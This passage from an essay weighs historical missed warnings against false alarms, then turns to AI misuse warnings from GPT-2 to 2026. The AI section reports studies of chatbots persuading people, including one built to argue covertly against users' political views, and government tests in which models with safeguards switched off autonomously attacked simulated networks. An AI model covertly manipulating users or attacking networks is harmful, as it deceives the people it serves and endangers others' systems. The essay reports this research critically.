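The judges in the criminal case also faced a narrower question than NAIIC did. They had to decide whether the warning was certain enough to make particular executives criminally liable for not shutting the plant down. An executive can be innocent by that standard and still have made a poor decision. TEPCO's own engineers had calculated the danger and wanted to act on it, so Fukushima was a missed warning even if nobody could have predicted the events of 11 March.

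### How many people it harmed

The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation reported in 2021 that it had found no harm to Fukushima residents' health that was directly attributable to radiation. It also thought future effects were unlikely to be detectable. Adults in the evacuated towns received an average of less than 6 millisieverts in the first year, compared with a worldwide average of about 2.4 a year from natural sources. Doctors have found hundreds of thyroid cancers among people who were children at the time of the accident. The Committee thinks this is mainly because sensitive scanners picked up tumours that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, though some epidemiologists disagree. The Japanese government has accepted radiation as the cause of one plant worker's death from lung cancer.

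The evacuation did far more harm than the radiation. About 150,000 people left their homes, and Fukushima Prefecture has attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the aftermath of the disaster, from causes such as interrupted medical care, exhaustion and suicide. The count includes some people displaced by the earthquake or tsunami, but the nuclear evacuation accounts for most of it. The earthquake and tsunami left nearly 20,000 people dead or missing across Japan.

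Some researchers argue that many evacuees would have been safer at home or should have returned much sooner. That may be right for the less contaminated towns, but officials had to decide before they knew how much radiation would escape. Wind carried most of it out to sea. In late March 2011 the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission warned the prime minister that in the worst case people as far as 250 kilometres away, including those in Tokyo, might have to leave.

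### The cost of avoiding nuclear power

Supporters of nuclear power reply that fear of it has killed more people than the accident did, because countries burned more coal and gas instead. Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato estimated in 2019 that Japan and Germany could have prevented about 28,000 deaths from air pollution between 2011 and 2017 by cutting coal power rather than nuclear.

The estimate depends heavily on the number of deaths assumed for each unit of electricity. A widely used European figure for coal is about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, with a range of 6 to 98, so the true total could be four times higher or lower. Modern Japanese coal plants are probably cleaner than the European ones behind that figure. The estimate also assumes that governments could have closed coal plants instead. Japan replaced much of its nuclear power with imported gas, which causes about a ninth as many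 deaths per unit as coal.

In another study, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi examined the rise in electricity prices after the reactors closed. They estimated that higher prices led people to heat their homes less, and that at least 1,280 more people died in cold weather between 2011 and 2014 as a result. This assumes that the price rises, rather than something else that changed after the disaster, explain the extra deaths.

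The comparison with coal is largely right about energy policy, although the exact figures are uncertain. Coal kills many people every year without causing much alarm. But nuclear power's good average record did not justify leaving generators in a basement by the sea. Supporters of nuclear power have particular reason to regret TEPCO's decision, because Japan shut down its reactors after the accident, and a few waterproof doors could have prevented that at comparatively little cost.

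### Restarts

Japan replaced NISA with a more independent regulator in 2012, and since 2013 companies have had to prepare for larger tsunamis and long power cuts before they can restart a reactor. According to Nippon.com's *Map of Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026*, 15 of the country's 54 pre-accident reactors have restarted, including one at Onagawa. TEPCO restarted its first, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, in January 2026. Haberler (2026), a Turkish news site, reported in November that reactor 7 at the same plant would stay shut for more than another year because TEPCO is late in building a required anti-terrorism facility.

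The government now wants more nuclear power, partly to supply AI data centres. In June its industry ministry proposed rebuilding two to five ageing reactors by the 2040s, according to Reuters' *Japan proposes rebuilding ageing nuclear plants to meet power demand* (2026).

In September 2026 the Chubu Electric Power Company withdrew its application to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, on a coast long known for its earthquake risk. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that an independent committee found that staff felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate the earthquake data they gave the regulator. The regulator said in July that the company had tried to hide data after the investigation began.

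## What the historical cases share, and how often alarms were false

At Fukushima, TEPCO had a calculated warning, more than two years to act on it and some cheap remedies, and the flood still caught the plant unprepared. Biologists in 1974 had much less to go on and did far better. Putting the same questions to each of the historical cases helps to show why some went well and others did not:

| Case | Small, visible failures early on? | Harm reversible? | Could people halt use? | Independent measurement? | Correction faster than deployment? | Why the fear faded |
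|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying by card online | Yes | Yes, by refund | Yes, card by card | Partly | Yes | Work reduced the danger |
| Computer worms | Yes, in 1988 | Mostly | No | Partly | Yes for infections, no for damage | People tolerated the harm |
| Data theft from the cloud | Few before 2019 | No | With difficulty | Partly, by auditors | Not at first | The harm had not arrived; later, work reduced the danger |
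| Recombinant DNA in *E. coli* K-12 | None, but experiments took their place | Biologists feared not | Yes, in 1974 | Partly | Yes, precautions came first | The danger was not real |
| Year 2000 fault | Yes, before 2000 | Mostly | No | Partly | Yes, in critical systems | Work reduced the danger; the chip scare was a false alarm |
| Leaded petrol | In factories, not among the public | No | Yes in 1925, slowly by 1970 | Not until the 1960s | No | Nobody could see the harm |
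| Space shuttle | Yes, on many flights | No | Yes, before any launch | No | No | The harm had not arrived |
| Fukushima Daiichi | No, only calculations | Partly | Yes, at high cost | No | No | The harm had not arrived |

### What separates absorbed risks from disasters

Early failures distinguish the cases less well than one might expect. NASA had years of damaged seals to learn from, while nobody had fallen ill from recombinant DNA when biologists stopped work. Small failures helped most when whoever could prevent the next one lost money. A bank that refunded a shopper had an immediate reason to improve its fraud checks, whereas NASA lost very little when an O-ring eroded but the shuttle returned safely.

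Being able to stop was not enough to prevent harm either. NASA could have postponed any launch, and several American cities did ban leaded petrol. The year 2000 computer problem had a fixed deadline, yet that case went fairly well. A pause helps only if people use it to learn what they need to know. The biologists could test their bacteria within months, but the experts who studied leaded petrol in 1925 had seven months to look for a harm that might take decades to appear.

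Whether the danger was measured independently fits the outcomes better. In all three disasters, the people who assessed the danger depended on the organization causing it or were too close to that organization. Ethyl and General Motors paid for the research on lead, the shuttle programmes funded their own safety staff, and an inquiry by Japan's parliament found that the country's nuclear regulator had colluded with the industry. In the cases that went better, outsiders did at least part of the checking.

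The cattle disease BSE, which is not in the table, supports the same conclusion. British vets identified it in 1986, and officials reassured the public by saying there was no evidence of danger to people. According to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001), nobody ever surveyed how many infected cattle without symptoms were entering the food supply. Research into whether cows passed the disease to their calves began only in 1989 and eventually showed they did. The agency calls this a classic case of mistaking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm".

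Reversibility matters because it lets people learn by trial and error. A card company can refund a stolen payment, but a child's IQ loss from lead exposure is permanent. Recombinant DNA is an exception, because biologists feared an irreversible escape and yet none of them came to regret the work. They had taken precautions as if the harm would be permanent, and the K-12 strain of E. coli also turned out to be too weak to cause it.

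The agency suggests treating permanence as a warning sign even when nobody knows what the harm might be. Its example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators and spray cans. For decades nobody suspected that they could damage the ozone layer, but chemists knew that they lasted a long time and would spread everywhere. People could therefore have predicted that any problem with CFCs would take many years to go away.

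The speed of correction matches the outcomes best, but partly by definition, because a risk counts as absorbed only if correction caught up with it. Comparing the speed of correction with the speed of adoption is useful only when people can do it in advance. They could have done so with leaded petrol, because most American petrol contained lead decades before independent researchers measured its effects.

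### Collingridge's dilemma

Orben shares the worry about late correction with the technology theorist David Collingridge, who explained in 1980 why it happens so often. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, he concluded, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

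Leaded petrol fits the second half of the dilemma closely. In 1925 a ban would have made a few companies give up a two-year-old product. By 1970 refineries and car makers had built their business around it. The first half fits less well, because Yandell Henderson and Alice Hamilton had described the danger correctly at the start, but they lacked independent measurements. Collingridge was aware of this obstacle. Genus and Stirling report that the domination of a field by a few experts is called the "Kehoe" problem, after Ethyl's toxicologist.

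Recombinant DNA largely escaped the dilemma because doubts arose while only a few laboratories were doing the work. The legal scholar Edward Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that research is easier to control than products, because scientists depend on public money and mostly know one another. His two later examples are experiments that made dangerous flu viruses spread more easily between mammals and the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. He admits that the good outcomes so far could be due to either sound judgment or luck.

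Parson also thinks Collingridge was too gloomy, because a new technology does not always bring an unfamiliar danger. A new engine still emits gases that chemists understand, and regulators can limit them with rules they already have. The slowest and most bitter disputes came when scientists discovered that something already in wide use did harm in a way no one had known about, as when CFCs turned out to destroy ozone. Lead partly fits this pattern, because doctors had known for centuries that it was poisonous, but not that small amounts could harm children who seemed healthy.

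Collingridge also listed features that make mistakes expensive to correct: long construction times, large units, heavy investment and specialized infrastructure. He used nuclear power and the space shuttle as examples. These features help explain why TEPCO did not want to build a seawall, but not why it left the generator rooms unsealed, since sealing them would have been cheap.

### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

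The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some accidents would happen even if everyone took warnings seriously. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, he recalls developing the idea after someone asked him for a paper on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He published the idea in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*.

Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means separate small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can work out what is happening.

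A *Book Review* written for an Ohio University course describes how this happened at Three Mile Island. Two pumps in the cooling system stopped. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the pumps' valves closed two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure and stuck open. A control panel light suggested that it had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. All this took 13 seconds. The operators did not realize that the reactor was losing water, so they followed their training and reduced the emergency water supply.

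Adding backups does not fully solve the problem, because engineers can design them only for failures they have thought of. Perrow also saw a conflict between two demands on the operators of such plants. They must follow central instructions closely, because the effects of one wrong step can spread, but they must also be free to improvise when faults combine in a way no instructions cover.

His theory explains the big cloud outages at Amazon and Microsoft well, because both began when separate processes or faults combined unexpectedly. Card payments are much more loosely coupled, because a bank can reverse a fraudulent charge weeks later.

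The theory fits the three disasters less well. Challenger was lost because one part failed in a way that engineers had been measuring for years. Perrow wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Fukushima was an "unpredictable, cascading disaster". The failures did cascade once water entered the plant, but TEPCO's engineers had calculated that such flooding might happen. Leaded petrol is outside the theory because Perrow left ordinary pollution out of his definition of an accident.

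Some of Perrow's forecasts were too pessimistic. He ranked DNA accidents with nuclear power and nuclear weapons as potentially the most catastrophic, and he thought airlines had failed to improve their safety record despite strong reasons to do so. Parson reports that fatal airline accidents have continued to decline for decades, which he attributes to layers of backup and careful study of minor failures. This record supports the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who examines the same kinds of system as Perrow but is more confident that people can manage them, according to *High reliability organizations* (2019). Perrow's theory is a good guide to which systems can surprise their operators, but it is not a good guide to how often this will happen.

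### Why eight cases cannot prove a rule

These eight cases are not a random sample. The shuttle and Fukushima are famous because they ended in disaster, and Asilomar is famous because scientists stopped their own work. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case ended, which can influence the choice between "no" and "partly".

With only eight cases, a pattern can easily appear by chance. Suppose the answers to a yes-or-no question were as random as coin tosses. Eight tosses can fall in 256 ways, and 18 of these would separate the good outcomes from the bad with at most one exception, so a single question has a 7 percent chance of seeming to explain the outcomes. With five questions, the chance that at least one does is about 30 percent.

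The results also depend on what counts as a case. Fukushima Daiichi is a missed warning, but Parson counts civilian nuclear power as a whole among the well-managed risks. He argues that if the United States replaced its coal plants with Chernobyl-type Soviet reactors, even three Chernobyl-scale disasters a year, at about 4,000 deaths each, would kill fewer people than the 13,200 who died from coal pollution in 2010. Both judgments can be right, since one concerns a decision at a single plant and the other an industry's death toll. Parson adds that a low death toll over a few decades does not prove that people have rare catastrophes under control.

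### Counting false alarms

The main attempt to go beyond a few chosen cases started with a gap in the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume on missed warnings. Its editors had also asked industry representatives for cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner then searched for such cases and published their results in a 2007 journal article, *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health*. Hansen and Tickner also published the results in the agency's 2013 volume, in a chapter titled *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

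They defined a regulatory false positive as a case in which authorities suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label, but later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. They took "high confidence" from a scale used in climate science, where it means 67 to 95 percent.

They searched the literature and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, which gave them 88 alleged cases of over-regulation. Most came from a few books and reports by critics of regulation. They checked each case against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then against national reviews, and used individual studies only if there were no reviews. When expert bodies disagreed, they usually did not accept the case as a false positive. They sorted the 88 cases as follows:

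| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Unresolved ("the jury is still out") | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

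The four false positives involved saccharin, an artificial sweetener; the 1976 American vaccination programme against swine flu; limits on food irradiation; and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a fungus called Southern corn leaf blight ruined the harvest again. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false positives are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, and that fear of them should not stop governments from taking precautions.

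Only two of the four fears, those about saccharin and irradiation, concerned a product or technology. The other two concerned a virus and a fungus, so they have little to do with the normalization argument.

### Objections to the count

The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, objected in a commentary published by Cambridge Network that the definition excludes any scare that did not lead to regulation. The clearest example is the fear that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link, but Hansen and Tickner classified the case as an unregulated alarm because health agencies had kept recommending the vaccine. The Alliance mistakenly says they called it unresolved. Its main objection is still sound, because a scare can do great harm without leading to regulation.

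They classified mobile phones as unresolved because most studies had followed users for less than ten years, which was defensible in 2013. In 2024, a review for the World Health Organization found no link with brain cancer, even among people who had used phones for ten years or more. Some of the 32 unresolved cases will probably also turn out to be false alarms, and others real dangers.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, agreed that testing the precautionary principle against past cases was an excellent idea, but argued that the study labelled highly uncertain risks as "real". For example, he argued that it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and some statistical associations as proven causes.

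Some of the classifications are also odd. The 2013 list treats BSE and its human form as unresolved, although the agency's 2001 volume had used BSE as a leading example of a missed warning. The category of alarms that led to no regulation contains the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that seriously injured many women, so it includes real dangers as well as imaginary ones.

Critics of regulation also had loose standards. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which supplied many of the 88 cases, includes scares in which "a very small risk was exaggerated". A risk can be both real and exaggerated, so the two sides were partly answering different questions.

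The study shows that critics of regulation had few well-documented examples of rules against dangers that did not exist. It cannot show how often alarms are false, because the researchers started with alleged false alarms rather than all alarms. Within their list, the share that were false depends on the definition. Four of the 88 cases, or about 5 percent, were counted as false, but if every unresolved case and every unregulated alarm also proved false, the total would be 47, or 53 percent.

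The European Environment Agency's own collection is no better as a sample, because its editors were looking for late responses and so found many. The agency's *More or less precaution?* reports that only five of the 34 case studies in the two volumes describe precautionary action.

### A count that starts with the warnings

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a better starting point, a list of 31 public controversies over technology between 1948 and 1971 that another researcher had compiled in the 1970s. With decades of hindsight, he judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13, or 42 percent, were false, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. The 31 were not a random sample, since they had all become public controversies. Even if they were, the true share of false alarms could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-fifths.

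Mazur also looked for signs that could have distinguished true warnings from false ones at the time. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared on their own were also true more often than those that came amid other health scares. The amount of news coverage made no difference.

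These signs help on average but fail in some of the most important cases. Rachel Carson wrote *Silent Spring*, her warning about the pesticide DDT, as a journalist and soon after several other scares. The MMR scare began with a paper on 12 children in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal. Berg and his colleagues were highly reputable scientists, but their fears about K-12 proved unfounded.

### What false alarms cost

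The swine flu programme did the most direct harm of the four false positives. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, and one died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, but others feared that distribution would then take too long. Two later studies, one of them a British study with only six volunteers, suggested that the virus was mild.

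About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine when the government suspended the programme in December. By then doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. The epidemic never came. The programme cost about $125 million, and more than 4,100 lawsuits added roughly $100 million.

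The decision was not obviously wrong, as Hansen and Tickner point out. The 1968 flu pandemic had killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. A vaccination programme that could have prevented all of that would have been worth its $225 million even if such a pandemic had only a 6 percent chance of happening. No vaccine would have prevented all of it, so the chance would have had to be higher.

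The MMR scare caused harm even though governments rejected it. In England, the share of two-year-olds vaccinated fell from about 92 percent in the mid-1990s to 80 percent in 2003–04. In 2012 and 2013, measles infected more than 1,000 people around Swansea, in Wales, many of them teenagers whose parents had refused the vaccine years earlier. One man died.

Other false alarms did less harm because people had alternatives. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to operate in humans. It stayed on sale with a warning label, and companies developed other sweeteners. Delays in approving food irradiation, which kills bacteria, may have caused some illness, but better hygiene can prevent much of the same illness.

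Nitrites, which the study did not count as a false positive, show that regulators can reduce a danger without banning the product. Nitrites prevent botulism in cured meat but can form chemicals that cause cancer. In 1978 American officials lowered the permitted amount and required producers to add a compound that blocks the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no detectable levels of the harmful chemicals.

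Hansen and Tickner argue that false alarms do less harm than missed warnings because people discover them sooner and they affect fewer people. Swine flu fits this argument, since it was over in a year, while leaded petrol lasted half a century. But their estimates leave out the loss of credibility that Mazur stresses, which makes it harder for regulators to deal with the next risk.

### How much a failed warning proves

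A failed warning counts against the person who made it only to the extent that it was confident, though people who list past panics usually give every failed warning the same weight. If someone warns of a 10 percent risk and nothing happens, the odds that the risk was 10 percent rather than zero fall only to 0.9 times what they were. After ten independent warnings of this kind, all of which fail, the odds fall to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, times their original value.

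In general, if a forecast gives a disaster the probability p, its failure multiplies the odds by 1 − p. For someone who starts out thinking it equally likely that the forecasts are right and that there is no danger, the results are:

| Stated chance of disaster | Factor after one failure | Belief that the forecasts were right, after one failure | After ten independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
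| 10 percent | 0.9 | 47 percent | 26 percent |
| 50 percent | 0.5 | 33 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 90 percent | 0.1 | 9 percent | Practically zero |

One failed forecast at 90 percent counts against a forecaster as much as 22 failed warnings at 10 percent. In 1985 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance of an accident worse than Three Mile Island by 2005 at 50 percent or more, according to a review of *Normal Accidents* published that year. No American reactor had one, which is real evidence against the estimate. Hans Morgenthau's claim that nuclear war was unavoidable, one of the failures on Mueller's list, ruled out a peaceful outcome. Senator Bennett had allowed for a mild outcome in 2000, so the quiet new year hardly counts against him.

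The ten warnings also have to be independent. Ten people who repeat a forecast based on the same mistaken assumption have made roughly one mistake, not ten. A quiet outcome is even weaker evidence against a warning that led people to act. If repairs cut a 10 percent risk in half, for example, the factor is 0.95 instead of 0.9.

Lists of past panics are also misleading when they leave out the warnings that came true. Of the warnings in Mazur's 31 controversies, 18 were valid and 13 were false. Someone who listed only the false ones could easily conclude that such warnings are never right.

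## Warnings about the misuse of language models, from GPT-2 to 2026

AI has its own well-known example of a failed warning. In February 2019 the American research company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent text, but published only a small version because it feared people would misuse the full one. Nine months later, having seen little sign of misuse, it published the full version. People who think the dangers of AI are exaggerated have cited the episode ever since. Two of the fears, about persuasion and cyberattacks, look different when checked against the far stronger models developers have since built.

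### What OpenAI held back

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learned to predict the next word by training on 8 million web pages. By predicting one word after another, it could continue any opening a user typed, often for several paragraphs. About half of its attempts were reasonable on popular subjects such as Brexit, but it did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor.

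OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed four possible misuses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, filling social media with abusive or fake posts, and producing spam and phishing messages. OpenAI said it was withholding the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It called the decision an experiment and added, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could build a similar model, so it expected the delay mainly to buy time for discussion.

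OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February. In May it adopted a staged release, publishing larger versions in steps and watching for misuse before releasing the full model. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and Synced (2019) reported the release of the full model on 5 November.

Some of what OpenAI learned was worrying. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected some of the better samples. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But withholding the model was also becoming less effective. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker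 Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

### What nine months of watching could show

OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had organized disinformation or harassment before. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that some people there talked about misusing GPT-2, but few had the skill or any definite plan. The researchers attributed the talk to media attention after the announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. They concluded that threats from less skilled people were "not as immediate as we previously thought". They could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who do not discuss their plans on public forums.

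When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It added that it could not be aware of every threat, and that misuse would become more likely as language models wrote more reliably and coherently.

This was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the public had been using only the smaller versions, and the largest of those had been out for less than three months. The years since November 2019 are a better test, since anyone could download the full model. A Harvard student, Max Weiss, had shown in October 2019 that misuse was possible. As an experiment, he used GPT-2 to write about 1,000 comments on an Idaho health policy and submitted them to a US government website, where they made up more than half of the comments received. He then withdrew them. But researchers have not traced any major disinformation campaign to GPT-2, so OpenAI's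 warning about that model was probably a false alarm. The staged release explains little of this, because the absence of major campaigns continued after the full model was released.

### How the warning grew in the retelling

According to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), the academic reaction was largely negative, and some people accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The EFF, a digital rights group, criticized the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. MIT Technology Review reported in August that Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that the fanfare was justified. OpenAI's Jack Clark told the magazine that the company wanted to set a precedent for later models. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the model on similar grounds, arguing that developers have to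 consider misuse as models become more powerful.

News coverage soon presented OpenAI's uncertainty as a firm judgment. The Gradient's essay *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* mentions a flurry of articles about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. In November 2019, the headline of The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* attributed the judgment to OpenAI. A later summary by AbuAssar, *OpenAI's GPT-2*, says that OpenAI "deemed" the model too dangerous to release, but the passages it quotes from the announcement do not support this.

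The stronger wording makes the failure look much worse than it was. A failed warning counts more against a forecaster the more confident the forecaster was. OpenAI never stated a probability, but if it had thought serious misuse was 20 percent likely, the absence of such misuse would multiply the odds that it was right by 0.8. If it had been 95 percent sure, the factor would be 0.05, one-sixteenth as large.

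### Persuasion by 2026

OpenAI worried that programs like GPT-2 would make disinformation campaigns cheaper. GPT-2 could write an article but could not hold a sensible argument with a reader. Current models can do this better than people who argue for a living.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in experiments that covered nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation lasting about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The results, in points on the scale compared with a chat about something unrelated, were:

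| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had collected money for the charity for years.

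The AI models seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were poor at telling them apart. This is close to what OpenAI feared in 2019. But when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the shift from talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

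These participants were paid to sit through an argument about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, it began to argue covertly against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Other participants used an unaltered chatbot for all eight weeks, and some then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

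The covert arguments moved support for the policy by about 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. The true effect of the covert arguments could be anywhere from −1.6 to 3.7 points, although a finer attitude scale showed a slight shift.

Covert persuasion had so little effect partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to attempt it. It brought up basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered the subject. Participants who met the arguments more than twice as often as others were no more persuaded, probably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Some participants also noticed the attempted persuasion, and on average the group with the altered chatbot rated it as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

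The two studies agree about how persuasive AI is once an argument begins, but how often such arguments will happen outside experiments is still disputed. In late September 2026, with American elections approaching, only about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting. Hackenburg and colleagues also think exposure may matter more than persuasive skill.

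Velez and colleagues do not call AI persuasion harmless, and even a small effect could decide a close election. If half the voters in a two-sided race used a chatbot that shifted their support by 1 point, total support would move by half a point. The gap between the sides would change by a full point, because every vote one side loses goes to the other. In the 2020 US presidential election, the gap in Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin was smaller than that. But the researchers chose basic income as their topic because opinions about it should be easy to change, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

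OpenAI's warning about persuasion was early. Language models now have the ability it warned about, but nobody has shown that AI has changed the opinions of a whole electorate. Safeguards in the models have done little to prevent this, since the models in both studies argued for whichever side the researchers assigned them. The main protection so far is that few people choose to discuss politics with a chatbot, and that could change as people rely on chatbots for more of their news and advice.

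### Cyberattack tests from April to December 2026

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, the only cybercrimes it specifically warned about were spam and phishing, though it allowed for uses that nobody could yet foresee. GPT-2 could not break into a computer, but by 2026 the leading models could attack whole networks without human help.

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, tests this on simulated company networks. The first, called The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended, and a complete attack on it has 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The second, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment. The third, Zero Energy, is much better protected. The Institute reported these results in 2026:

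| Month | Model | Network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | A newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | The same newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| December | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

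The April figures come from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No earlier model had completed any of these networks. The May figures come from Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. By then, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the networks, so the improvement was not confined to one company.

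The Institute and its partners spent five months building the Zero Energy network. They followed many recommended defences and, unlike in the earlier networks, did not deliberately leave a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median attack by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

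These tests were easier than real attacks in some ways. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, no security staff defended the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The results therefore do not show how often an attack on a well-run company would succeed, but they are evidence of how quickly the models improved. In April, the best model had failed most of its attempts on a much weaker network.

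### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and held it back from general release because of its hacking ability. Under an initiative called Project Glasswing, it gave a limited group of partners access to the model for defensive use, according to the security consultancy Airbus Protect (2026). Anthropic wanted them to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a model as good. Axios (2026) reported that the US National Security Agency had access, while CISA, the agency that helps protect American civilian networks, did not.

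Critics again suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes their argument that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a fair objection to the idea that only Anthropic had something dangerous, but it does little to weaken the warning itself, because a second model with similar abilities increases the danger.

Anthropic also had better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. OpenAI guessed at what people might do with GPT-2, while the Institute tested Mythos Preview within days of its announcement and confirmed that it could carry out a long attack by itself. The delay also had a clearer purpose, because software companies can fix flaws once they learn of them, whereas in 2019 there was little for anyone to repair.

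Such a delay probably gains only months. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyber tasks. The gap had since narrowed, though the Institute did not know whether open models would match the latest jump in capability as quickly.

### The rise in attacks

In 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known weaknesses. In the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, three of its specialists described attacks of this kind that they had been seeing since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacks affected organizations in several sectors, and that attackers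 were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

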